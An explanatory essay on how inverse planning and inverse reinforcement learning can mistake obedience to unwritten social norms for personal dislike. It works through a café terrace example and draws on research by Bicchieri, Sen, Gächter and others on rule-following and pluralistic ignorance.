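# Mistaking compliance with social norms for personal preference in inverse planning

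## What is the difference between obeying a norm and having a preference?

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goals, desires or beliefs from their actions. An observer assumes that people act more or less sensibly on what they want, and looks for the wants that would make the observed actions sensible. Psychologists use the idea to explain how people understand one another. Machine-learning researchers use a related method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which recovers a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action) from recorded behaviour. Both methods run into difficulty because people also follow social norms, which are shared expectations about what members of a group should or should not do, and they follow some of these without liking them. An observer who explains every action by wants can therefore mistake obedience to a rule for a dislike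 of what the rule forbids.

Suppose that women in a town never sit on the café terrace, though no sign forbids it. A software assistant books tables for the townspeople and learns their tastes from their past choices. The women may dislike the terrace, or they may be following an unwritten rule against sitting there, in which case their choices are little evidence of whether they would enjoy it. The difference starts to matter when one of the women travels to a city where anyone can sit anywhere and the assistant has to book her a table.

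### From actions back to wants

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, explain the term "inverse planning" by comparison with vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision infers the scene from the image. Likewise, planning produces a course of action from a goal, and understanding an action means inferring the goal from it. Both inferences are ill-posed, since many scenes fit one image and many goals fit one action, so the observer needs prior knowledge to choose among them.

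What a person gives up to get something is one of the better clues to their preferences. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but had to work harder for one. The infants expected the agent to prefer that goal.

To turn this into a calculation, one needs a model of how wants produce choices. The usual model makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value:

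$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta V(a'))}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, and the sum runs over all the actions available to her. $\beta$ sets how consistently she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always picks the best action. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, or the softmax rule. According to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), it is the most common way of modelling people who are roughly but not perfectly rational. Allowing for imperfect choices is useful because otherwise an odd action would have probability zero under every goal, and the observer could infer nothing from it.

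Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards. In the version of Baker and colleagues,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

By this formula, a goal is more credible the better it predicts what the person did and the more credible it was beforehand. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same choice rule, with the estimated cost of a plan in place of its value, to predict how long players in a treasure hunt will watch another player before moving themselves. Its predictions correlated at 0.83 with what people did. In both models, the cost of an action is distance or effort, and there is no term for what other people will think of it.

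### The terrace in numbers

Let sitting indoors be worth 0 to every woman in the town, and let the terrace be worth $r$, which is +3 for a woman who likes it and −3 for one who dislikes it. This $r$ is her intrinsic preference, what she would want from the terrace apart from any social expectation about it. If the town has a norm against women on the terrace, breaking it lowers the value of the terrace by a norm cost $c$. Set $c$ at 6 when others are watching and at 0 when nobody is. With $\beta$ at 1, the choice formula for two options shrinks to

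$$P(\text{terrace}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r-c))}$$

and it gives these chances of finding a woman outside:

| | No norm, or nobody watching ($c=0$) | Norm, others watching ($c=6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the terrace ($r=+3$) | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Dislikes the terrace ($r=-3$) | 4.7% | 0.01% |

The same 4.7% appears in the cells for a woman who dislikes the terrace in a town with no rule and a woman who likes it in a town with one, because $r-c$ is −3 in both. The sizes of $r$ and $c$ are arbitrary. Only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in value matters, so doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every value, and would lower the 4.7% to about a quarter of one percent. Setting $c$ to 6 keeps the arithmetic readable, but a town where women never sit outside would need a larger $c$, and even then the formula would not reach exactly zero.

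In a town with no terrace rule, an assistant can infer whether a woman likes the terrace from where she sits. It starts with even odds. Women who dislike the terrace sit indoors 95.3% of the time, and women who like it do so 4.7% of the time, so after this woman sits indoors once, the odds that she dislikes it are about twenty to one. After a second visit indoors, they exceed four hundred to one. This inference is sound without the rule, but an assistant whose formula omits $c$ would reach the same odds in the town that has the rule, and there it would be wrong about every woman who likes the terrace.

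### Two definitions of a social norm

So far the norm is just a number that someone subtracts. Two accounts differ on what kind of thing it is.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri builds norms out of preferences and beliefs. In Bicchieri (2006), *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

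1. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it, on condition that (a) they believe enough others follow it, and (b) they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and may be ready to reward or punish them.

She calls (a) empirical expectations and (b) normative expectations. Normative expectations may include the threat of sanctions, from gossip to ostracism, which only some people need in order to conform. The key phrase in the definition is "on condition that". A woman in the town meets the definition if she would stop wanting to stay indoors once she believed that other women no longer stayed in, or that nobody expected her to.

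A norm in this sense can exist without anybody visibly following it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. The Ik had a norm of returning favours, and they went to great trouble to avoid owing any, even mending leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help. An observer counting returned favours would have found few, though the norm was influencing what people did.

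Bicchieri's appendix also includes a penalty for breaking a norm. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Under a norm of cooperation, the value of cheating a cooperator is $4 - 2k$, where 2 is the victim's loss and $k$ is the player's sensitivity to the norm. A player with $k$ above 1 therefore does better by cooperating. If the other player defects, the penalty disappears. This is $r - c$ with $c$ applied only when the other player cooperates. It does not carry over to the café unchanged, because Bicchieri's penalty depends on someone else's lost payoff, and the woman on the terrace causes no such loss unless her neighbours' displeasure counts as one. A constant $c$ avoids that question.

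Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, explain compliance with norms through the threat of punishment. In their model in *What is Law?*, a seller deals with two buyers and can cheat either one. Losing one buyer would not deter him, but a boycott by both would. The buyers have private and differing ideas of what counts as cheating, so they need a public scheme that classifies acts as wrongful or not. Given such a scheme, each joins a boycott over a wrong done to the other, because staying out would signal that the arrangement was no longer worth supporting. The seller foresees this and does not cheat, even though the model has no police force. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), they say explicitly that they do not presume any inborn disposition to follow rules. The penalties they have in mind are lost cooperation and lost reputation.

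That theory is about law, and nobody enacted the terrace rule. An essay on AI agents and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends the theory to cases of this kind. A group's classification of conduct can be entirely implicit, so that an outsider can learn it only from what people reliably punish or avoid and what they say when asked. The essay counts as punishment any response that leaves people worse off for what they did, including mockery. On this view, the terrace rule consists of the townspeople's shared classification of a woman on the terrace as out of order, together with the stares, the remarks and the waiter who takes twenty minutes to come. The norm cost is the punishment she can expect.

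The two accounts differ on motive. Hadfield and Weingast's agents avoid what others punish, and their compliance needs no further explanation. Bicchieri thinks this leaves too much out, and points to the traveller who tips at a roadside diner she will never visit again, where she faces no apparent penalty for not tipping. *What is Law?* narrows the gap by counting self-punishment as a form of enforcement, but the accounts still make different predictions about an empty square. If the norm cost is only expected sanctions, it disappears when the last onlooker leaves, but part of it remains if some women accept their neighbours' expectations as fair. Setting $c$ to 0 when nobody is watching follows the sanctions view and will misdescribe some people.

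The accounts also require different evidence. Sanctions happen in public, so Hadfield and Weingast's account is attractive for building a learner that has to work from observation. But when everyone obeys a rule, there are no sanctions to observe. Bicchieri makes the related point that a prohibition usually leaves no trace in behaviour. When nobody does the forbidden thing, an observer cannot tell whether the rule is the reason without finding out what people believe and expect.

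### Four women indoors

Complying with a norm means acting as it requires, for whatever reason. Endorsing a norm means judging, on reflection, that it is a good one to have. Many people comply with norms they don't endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Bicchieri gives the example of women who find the veil unpleasant and don't think anyone ought to wear it, but wear it because each believes the others think she ought to.

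Ana, Berta, Clara and Dora all drink their coffee inside.

Ana dislikes the terrace because of the glare and the traffic, and her $r$ is −3. She complies with the rule in the sense that she does what it requires, but she would sit inside even if there were no rules. She may still think the rule is a disgrace, since disliking the terrace doesn't mean endorsing a ban on it.

Berta would love to sit outside ($r$ = +3), but she stays in because people would stare and gossip, or because she does not want to upset her mother-in-law. Bicchieri counts fear of punishment and the wish to please as separate motives, but both depend on somebody noticing, so Berta takes her cup outside when the square is empty.

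Clara would enjoy the terrace as much as Berta, but she stays in because she thinks people owe it to their neighbours to keep the customs of the place where they live. She would keep the opposite custom just as faithfully, and she has never asked whether this one is any good. Her motive is close to a third one that Bicchieri describes, accepting other people's expectations as legitimate. Sanctions don't influence such a person, so Clara stays in even when nobody is there to see her. The cost of 6 that drops to zero in an empty square therefore does not fit her.

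Dora likes the sun too, but she gladly gives it up because she thinks the rule is right. If the town debated dropping it, she would speak against the change. Her $r$ is still +3, because it measures how much she likes the chair in the sun, not whether she endorses the rule. If she would stay inside even after every other woman had moved outside, her commitment does not depend on what others do or expect, and Bicchieri would class it as a personal or moral norm rather than a social norm.

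In the city with no terrace rule, the assistant should book Ana a table inside and Berta one outside. Clara can sit outside too, since the local custom permits it, but the assistant should ask Dora. It can't work all this out from one number per woman, and years of sitting inside may also have changed what she enjoys.

### Habits, laws and walls

Some regular behaviour is collective habit rather than a social norm or one person's taste. Bicchieri observes that everyone in Pittsburgh wears a coat in winter and expects everyone else to, but the cold is reason enough to wear one without that expectation. If the women of the town stayed inside because the terrace sat in a freezing wind, the assistant would be right to infer that they prefer to be warm, even though they all share that preference.

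Unlike the terrace rule, a law has an identifiable source and, usually, formal penalties. If the town council had banned women from the terrace and set a fine, the assistant could look up the ban and include the fine in its formula as a cost. It cannot look up an unwritten rule. Bicchieri gives the example of the rule against staring at passers-by, which newcomers can learn only by trial and error. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a visitor in a foreign cafeteria who sees someone carry a tray the length of the room to return it, and who cannot tell whether the person likes returning trays or is following a local rule. They define a norm as a constraint shared by people in the same setting, whereas a desire belongs to one person.

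A physical obstacle is also a shared constraint, and inverse planning handles it well, as Baker and colleagues showed with mazes. Sixteen people watched an "alien", shown as a dot, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals. They knew that aliens could not pass through walls but could pass through gaps in them. When the dot went round a solid wall, viewers did not take the detour as evidence against either of the two goals on the far side. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round, they thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that was closer through the gap, because an alien that wanted that goal would have taken the shorter route.

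That reasoning is sound in a maze because every wall is visible. At the café, the assistant sees no barrier. The door is open and the terrace is a few steps beyond it, but the women do not go through.

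## Why does inverse planning read an obeyed rule as a dislike?

The assistant reaches the wrong conclusion even though its arithmetic is correct. Berta would enjoy the terrace but faces a norm cost of 6, so she sits outside on only 4.7% of her visits. Elena, who dislikes sitting outside and lives in a town with no terrace rule, also sits outside on 4.7% of hers. Because $r-c$ is −3 for both women, the assistant can't tell them apart from their booking records, however many it collects.

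Plenty of other women would leave the same record:

| $r$ | $c$ | Who she might be |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | Elena, who dislikes the terrace and faces no rule |
| 0 | 3 | A woman with no view about terraces, in a town with a mild rule |
| +3 | 6 | Berta |
| +10 | 13 | A woman who adores the terrace, in a town with a ferocious rule |
| −9 | −6 | A woman who loathes the terrace, in a town that expects women to sit there |

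In the last row $c$ is negative because the town now rewards sitting outside. A woman in that town who mildly disliked the terrace, at −3, would still sit there on 95.3% of her visits, and an assistant whose model left out the rule would infer that she likes it. Inverse planning can therefore mistake obedience to a requirement for a liking, just as it mistakes obedience to a prohibition for a dislike.

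### Why more visits do not help

Suppose the assistant has logged $n$ of Berta's visits, $k$ of them on the terrace. Write $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the two-option choice formula. The log-likelihood of a pair $(r,c)$, which measures how well the pair accounts for the log, is

$$\ell(r,c) = k\log\sigma(r-c) + (n-k)\log\big(1-\sigma(r-c)\big)$$

Add 1 to both $r$ and $c$ and $\ell$ does not change. If one pictures $\ell$ as a landscape over the two numbers, it has no summit, only a level ridge along which $r-c$ stays the same. Statisticians measure how much a set of observations can teach by the curvature of this landscape, the Fisher information:

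$$I = n\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The curvature is positive across the ridge, where $r$ rises as $c$ falls, and it grows with $n$. A thousand visits are enough to estimate $r-c$ with a standard error of about 0.15. But the curvature is zero along the ridge, where $r$ and $c$ rise together, however many visits are observed.

The same thing happens in IRL generally. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a learner that chooses the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task, and uses this kind of curvature to measure what the learner can learn from each set of conditions. If the curvature in some direction is zero, the learner cannot estimate the reward in that direction under those conditions, however many demonstrations it collects.

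So observing Berta doesn't change the assistant's relative beliefs about the hypotheses along the ridge. If it starts out considering "dislikes the terrace, no rule" nine times as probable as "likes the terrace, but there is a rule", the ratio is still nine to one after a thousand visits, because both hypotheses give every visit the same probability. Leaving $c$ out of the formula is equivalent to starting with an infinite ratio.

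### A formula with nowhere to put the rule

Every IRL method needs an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the behavioural model. The assistant's behavioural model is $P(\text{terrace})=\sigma(r)$. Berta's log shows her choosing the terrace 4.7% of the time, so the assistant solves for $r$ and gets −3. The model has no separate term for the stares and the slow waiter, so the assistant counts their whole effect as part of her taste for terraces. In general the estimate converges to $r-c$, so more data makes it more precise but still leaves it 6 below Berta's real taste.

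Tan and Ong built such a learner by removing norms from their model of how people explain others' actions, in which both norms and desires cause actions. In a littering scenario, the desire-only version correlated with participants' judgements at 0.772, compared with 0.934 for the full model. In a tray-returning scenario, both versions reached 0.944. Leaving norms out does not always worsen the fit, so a good fit is weak evidence that norms played no part.

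A preference for simple explanations favours reading obedience as dislike, because "dislikes the terrace" takes one number and "likes the terrace but obeys a rule" takes two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An observer who does not know how rational a person is cannot uniquely split that person's behaviour into a reward and a planning method. Even with a reasonable bias towards simplicity, the observer cannot distinguish the true split from others that would lead to very bad decisions if someone acted on them.

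The café formula contains a small example. Because $\beta$ multiplies the value, a woman with $r=+3$, no norm cost and $\beta=-1$ also sits outside 4.7% of the time. She likes the terrace but usually chooses what she likes less. This explanation is implausible, but we can rule it out only by making an assumption about people, because no number of bookings could do so. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as choosing well, not social norms in particular.

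### When the rule lapses

Berta moves to the city where anyone can sit anywhere. If the whole norm cost stays behind, she now sits on the terrace on 95.3% of her visits, and the assistant still predicts 4.7%. The cost may not vanish at once. She may half expect the stares for a while, or keep a little of the old discomfort:

| Norm cost left in the city | Berta sits outside | The assistant predicts |
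|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% |

The assistant could correct its mistake, but slowly. If it considers only +3 and −3, each outdoor visit divides the odds that she dislikes terraces by about twenty, the same factor by which each indoor visit raised them. It would therefore take about a hundred outdoor visits in the city to cancel a hundred indoor visits in the old town. This assumes that Berta picks her own table. If the assistant books for her and she accepts, the log gains more indoor visits, and if the assistant treats these as her free choices, it becomes more confident that she dislikes terraces.

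IRL researchers learn a reward instead of copying behaviour because a reward should carry over to new circumstances, but they know that learned rewards can transfer poorly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which rewards do transfer. The main remedy is to learn from at least two experts who share a reward but act in sufficiently different environments. Villin and colleagues build on the same idea.

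The remedy depends on the reward staying fixed while the surroundings change, but in the terrace example $c$ stays fixed along with $r$. Suppose a brass band starts to rehearse inside both cafés, so that the value of sitting indoors falls from 0 to −3. Berta and Elena now each sit outside half the time. If the terrace then moves up a flight of stairs, the climb puts them both off equally. An assistant could watch them through any number of such changes without telling them apart, because none of them changes $r$ or $c$. But $c$ does change when Berta reaches the city, and the assistant has counted it as part of her reward.

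The arithmetic in the brass band example also assumes that breaking a norm carries a finite penalty, which Berta will accept if the music is bad enough. Other people treat a rule more like an absolute prohibition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a case in which these two interpretations predict different behaviour. An expert can reach a goal by a short route worth 10 or a longer one worth 9, and always takes the longer one. One learner concludes that some point on the short route is off limits. Another concludes that passing through it carries a penalty of more than 1, say 1.5. Both reproduce the expert's behaviour. Then the longer route deteriorates until it is worth only 8. The learner with the prohibition still takes it, but the learner with the penalty now values the short route at $10-1.5=8.5$ and passes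 through the point that the expert always avoided.

Recording a rule as a dislike can fail in two opposite ways. The assistant keeps Berta indoors after the rule no longer applies, and it would send someone who strictly follows the rule outside once the band got loud enough. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a learner can absorb safety limits into its reward as penalties, but it must represent them explicitly for the reward to transfer efficiently to new tasks. However, many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations, as the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues notes, and methods that represent limits explicitly usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming the reward is known. That works for an engineer who knows that a driver wants to reach the airport, but the assistant was watching Berta because it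 didn't know what she wanted.

### What the terrace is worth to her

A wrong forecast may do no harm until somebody relies on it. But the same −3 is also used to measure how well off Berta is, and that use does harm even if she never leaves town.

Suppose the town council wants to know whether the rule makes women worse off. While the rule stands, Berta goes out on 4.7% of her visits, and each of those is worth $3-6=-3$ to her, so the terrace contributes −0.14 to her average visit. Without the rule, she would go out on 95.3% of visits at +3 each, an average of +2.86. Lifting the rule is therefore worth 3.00 per visit to her. But the assistant the council consults assigns the terrace a value of −3 for her and has no term for the rule. It predicts that she would go out on 4.7% of visits at −3 each with or without the rule, so it estimates that lifting the rule is worth nothing to her.

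The assistant's predictions about the town as it stands are as accurate as they can be, so there is no faulty forecast to notice, at least until the council acts.

### Acting on the wrong number

In the city, the assistant books Berta a table indoors. It estimates that this spares her something unpleasant, but each booking is worth 3 less to her than the table she would have liked best.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that actions directly reflect personal rewards, and they ran a simulation in which this assumption spoils an attempt to help. Three simulated chefs share a kitchen, two to a shift. One gets a reward for cooking, one for delivering dishes, and one for both. Each chef also weights the partner's reward by an altruism level between −0.25 and 0, so the chefs range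 from indifferent to mildly spiteful. Each chef acts on their own reward plus the partner's weighted reward, much as Berta acts on $r$ minus $c$.

Several learning methods each tried to infer what the chefs wanted for themselves from 1,000 recorded episodes. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that acted on the inferred rewards, and they chose how much weight it gave the remaining chef's reward. With MAMQL, an existing method that learned from a single pair of chefs, raising that weight did not improve the remaining chef's results and sometimes worsened them, because the partner was trying harder to supply things the chef did not want. A method that learned from the chefs in different pairings produced a partner that helped more as the weight increased. That method's error in the chef's results was 0.025, compared with 0.450 for MAMQL, on a scale where random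 guessing scores 1.

These chefs are much simpler than people. Their social motive had the mathematical form that the learners assumed, and they knew one another's rewards. Altruism towards a colleague also differs from fear of the neighbours' disapproval. But the simulation does isolate how an estimate that mixes personal preferences with social motives leads to unhelpful assistance, and this failure occurred even with social weights close to zero.

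### Sen and the last mango

Economists face the same problem because they usually infer preferences from choices, and a person who follows rules of conduct makes choices that do not match her tastes. Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) argues that such a person can still be maximising something, provided her preferences can take account of the act of choosing, including who makes the choice.

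Roughly, in Sen's account of self-imposed rules, a person faces a menu of options $S$ and chooses the one she likes best from $K(S)$, the options her rule permits. An observer can describe the same choices without mentioning the rule, by using a second ranking that puts every option outside $K(S)$ below every option inside it and otherwise leaves her tastes unchanged. A person with no rules who maximised this second ranking over $S$ would choose the same things. Sen calls the ranking an "as if" preference. It describes her choices but gives no reason to think that she actually likes the options in that order.

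Berta's −3 is an "as if" preference in this sense, made less negative by her occasional visits outside. Sen thinks the formal equivalence is sound but leaves out that the person is following a rule, which is what one would want to know about her conduct.

He also describes someone who prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from a fruit basket. With the café's numbers, an apple is worth 0 to her, a mango is worth +3, and taking the last mango carries a norm penalty of 6. If the basket holds one mango and plenty of apples, she takes the mango 4.7% of the time. If it holds two mangoes, taking one breaks no rule, and she takes a mango 97.6% of the time.

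No fixed ranking of fruit can produce both results, because her usual choice from the first basket implies that she ranks apples above mangoes, and her usual choice from the second implies the reverse. She breaks a principle economists call contraction consistency, under which someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. She picks a mango when there are two but not when there is only one.

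A learner that assigns each fruit a single number will fit her choices badly. Given equal amounts of data from both baskets, it assigns a mango about −0.3. It then predicts that she takes a mango 43% of the time from the first basket and 60% from the second, when she actually does so 4.7% and 97.6% of the time. An engineer who saw these errors would know the model was missing something.

The terrace rule produces no such errors because it applies whatever else the café offers. If the café adds a courtyard, a bar and a bench by the door, Berta still visits the terrace once for every twenty visits indoors. A single fixed ranking, with the terrace near the bottom, accounts for her choices from all these sets of options. Similarly, someone who follows a religious rule against pork refuses it on a long menu and on a short one, as someone who can't stand pork would.

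So choices can reveal only rules that permit or forbid an option depending on the alternatives, such as "don't take the last one" or "don't take the biggest slice". Even these can't be detected if the menu never varies. If the mango-lover is always offered the basket last and always finds one mango in it, her choices are as uninformative as Berta's.

The learner can remove the contradiction by treating "taking the last mango" and "taking a mango while others remain" as different options, each with its own number. It then records +3 for a mango and −3 for the last mango, which puts the reluctance in the right place but still records it as a dislike. Sen's mango-lover would be very pleased if someone else pressed the last mango on her, yet the −3 would produce the wrong advice for a host, which is to give it to somebody else. Sen makes the same point with a garden-party guest who would never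 rush to the most comfortable chair but would be delighted if the host steered her into it.

This test could expose the terrace rule if the neighbours mind a woman choosing to sit outside, because Berta may then be happy when a waiter seats her there. If they mind seeing her there at all, they will stare at her whoever chose the table, so the test could miss the rule.

### If the forecasts are right, what is lost?

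Someone who sees preferences as a summary of choices may think the difference between obeying a rule and disliking something doesn't matter. The number −3 predicts what Berta will choose from any menu the café could offer, and it is hard to see what else we should require of a preference.

Reading an obeyed rule as a dislike is right for some purposes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two reasons for inferring a reward. One is imitation, where it matters little whether the reward matches the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as it helps the machine copy the demonstrator. The café's owner is in a similar position when he decides how many chairs to put outside. He needs to know where women will sit, and he can predict that from $r-c$.

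The merged number is even the right guide for the assistant, as long as it books tables in the town and the rule stands. Berta would rather be indoors than outside with people staring at her. An assistant that somehow discovered her +3 but ignored the 6 would book her onto the terrace and leave her worse off. The merged number can also stay right after small changes, such as a brass band or a flight of stairs. The 2024 work on transferability gives conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert carries over to small changes in the environment.

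The other reason for inferring a reward is to find out what someone wants, and the objection fails in that case. Accuracy in the town is no evidence of accuracy in the city. The assistant would pass a test on Berta's next thousand bookings at home as easily as a rival that knew about the rule, because the two make identical predictions there. The council also asked about $r$ and $c$ separately, and no forecast of what Berta will do under the rule helps answer that.

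A learner can predict correctly in every possible setting only by separating the rule from the taste, and the bookings from one town don't allow that. So it concedes most of the point to object that "she would sit outside if the rule were lifted" is also a prediction, and that a learner that got every such prediction right would have nothing left to get wrong.

It also doesn't quite cover Dora, who gives up sitting in the sun because she thinks the rule is right. If her commitment has a weight of 6 everywhere, she sits outside on 4.7% of her visits in the city, the same as Ana, who hates the glare. The assistant can correctly predict Dora's choice of table in every town and still wrongly record that she dislikes the sun.

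## Why do people follow rules they may not endorse?

The café formula assumes that people obey a rule because they fear what others will do or say. An assistant that includes a norm cost could still misjudge the women it books for if some of them obey for other reasons.

### Waiting at a red light

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) measured how much people still obey rules when the usual reasons for doing so are removed. They ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Almost all of the experiments used the same small task.

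A participant sees a circle, a red traffic light and a finishing line. She starts with 20 money units, worth one US dollar in total, and loses one every second until the circle crosses the line. Her first click sends the circle to the light, where it stops, and her second sends it on. The light turns green after 12 seconds, but the second click works at any time. She reads in the instructions that she will earn the most by finishing as fast as she can, and that the rule is to wait for green. If she goes early, nobody loses anything or punishes her, and the researchers cannot tell who she is.

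Of the 7,732 people who did this, 65.6% obeyed the rule to wait at the traffic light, which cost them about half of what they could have earned. Some of this was probably inattention, because people who first had to answer questions about how the payment worked waited less often (57.8%) than those who went straight to the task (70.0%), but most of them still waited. When the researchers replaced the traffic light with a grey waiting area and a cross, so that nothing on the screen resembled a road, 59.7% waited.

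An observer whose model had no term for rules would conclude that most of these people enjoy looking at a red light and value it at roughly fifty cents. Nobody would accept that conclusion, because the rule is printed in the instructions. The assistant at the café draws the same kind of conclusion about Berta, but has no instructions to read.

### Four reasons to obey

Gächter and colleagues sort the motives for conformity into four, and their name for the scheme, CRISP, is an acronym for conformity (C) and its causes:

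- respect for rules (R), meaning that a person does what a rule demands because it is the rule;
- extrinsic incentives (I), such as fines or damage to one's reputation;
- social expectations (S), meaning beliefs about what others do and what they approve of, which match Bicchieri's empirical and normative expectations;
- social preferences (P), meaning concern for how one's action affects other people.

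In the basic task, the incentives favour going early, and doing so harms nobody else, so social preferences can't explain why people waited. That leaves respect for the rule and social expectations as explanations.

People have expectations about rule-following even for a task that people do alone and anonymously. The researchers described the task to people who had never done it and paid them for accurate guesses about others. Nearly 80% guessed that most people would consider waiting very socially appropriate, and the median guess was that 60% of participants would wait, close to the actual share.

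To test whether such beliefs affect behavior, the researchers asked new participants to choose between waiting and going early in each of five scenarios, which differed in how many other people disapproved of going early or how many waited. In separate experiments, they added consequences for going early. First, it cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Then it also carried a 10% chance of losing all the money from that round, which rose to 90% in the last version.

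| What changed | Share who waited |
|---|---|
| Others who disapprove of going early: from 0–20% to 81–100% | 35% → 56% |
| Others who wait: from 0–20% to 81–100% | 28.5% → 56% |
| Going early cancels the donation | 55% → 61% |
| It also carries a 10% chance of losing the money | 61% → 62% |
| The chance rises to 90% | 62% → 78% |

The weak threat did almost nothing. The strong one made waiting the profitable choice, and 22% of people still went early.

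People were also less likely to follow the rule when they saw others break it. In one experiment, participants did the task alone and then did it again while watching the recorded moves of up to six earlier participants. With no one to watch, 77% waited the second time, compared with 55% when all six others went early. Watching others obey barely raised the share who waited, but in groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered it by about eight percentage points.

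Participants differed more than the averages suggest. Across the five levels of disapproval, 19% waited every time, 29% never waited, 30% began to wait once enough others disapproved, and the remaining 22% followed no steady pattern. If all participants had been equally likely to wait in any given scenario and had chosen independently each time, at most about 6% would have waited all five times, because no more than 56% waited in any scenario and $0.56^5$ is about 0.06. By the same reasoning, at most 11% would never have waited. The actual figures of 19% and 29% are much higher, so the participants were not all weighing the same considerations in the same way.

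Gächter and colleagues use the people who always waited, about 23% across their pooled experiments, as a lower bound on respect for rules. This is a rough proxy, because some of them may just have been doing what an experimenter asked. The researchers reply that a rule is a demand, so the experiments were meant to study how people respond to demands. That answer is fair for a rule stated by someone in charge, but weaker for the terrace rule, which nobody announced. The researchers also note that their task rewards patience and that nearly all their participants were American online workers. They did not register their plans in advance. However, other researchers found similar obedience with a different task in five countries, where 56% of people followed a rule to put balls into a blue bucket, although a yellow one paid more.

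So people can follow a rule closely even when nobody gains from it and nobody punishes them for breaking it. The assistant cannot infer from a lack of frowns or slow service that no rule exists, or from a rule's survival that it benefits anyone. The result also suggests that women like Clara, who stays in even when the square is empty, are not rare.

The experiments did not measure whether participants thought the rule was good, and there was no obvious reason to endorse waiting for a light that controlled no traffic.

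### When everyone misjudges everyone else

If people obey partly because of what they think others expect, mistaken beliefs about those expectations can sustain a rule as well as accurate ones. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) quotes an older textbook's summary: "no one believes, but everyone thinks that everyone believes."

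The best-known example concerns student drinking. In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of student attitudes to alcohol at Princeton, where drinking was a conspicuous part of campus life. They asked students how comfortable they were with campus drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. In all four studies, students on the whole believed they were less comfortable than their peers.

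The comparison can reveal a shared error because the average of students' own ratings estimates how comfortable the typical student is. Suppose students rate their own comfort at 5 out of 10 on average, and their average guess about the typical student is 7. If the ratings are honest, the typical student is at 5, so the group's average guess is too high. Although any one student might really be less comfortable than most, most students can't be much less comfortable than the typical one.

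The method depends on students rating their own comfort honestly. If they understated it because a psychologist was asking, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one. One of the four studies asked about friends as well as the average student, and the gap appeared for friends too, although students presumably know their friends' views better. Another study followed students through a semester and found that men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly imagined, while women's did not.

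Larger surveys have found that people misjudge others' behaviour as well as their attitudes. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* (2005), research on more than 75,000 students at 130 American colleges found that in most cases students drank far less than their peers thought. The two researchers were campaigning for colleges to publish the true figures, so they had an interest in the result.

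An experiment by Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, gives better evidence that the mistaken belief affects behavior. New students joined a discussion that either explained pluralistic ignorance or covered how to make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less than the others. Self-reports of drinking are imperfect, but attention alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had discussed alcohol.

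Some people feel uneasy about drinking but do it because they think it is expected. People can uphold prohibitions for the same reason. Centola and colleagues cite a 1932 study of a religious community whose members publicly upheld rules against gambling, smoking and drinking but broke them in private. They also cite surveys from the late 1960s in which white Americans greatly overestimated other white Americans' support for racial segregation. More recently, researchers found that young married men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home.

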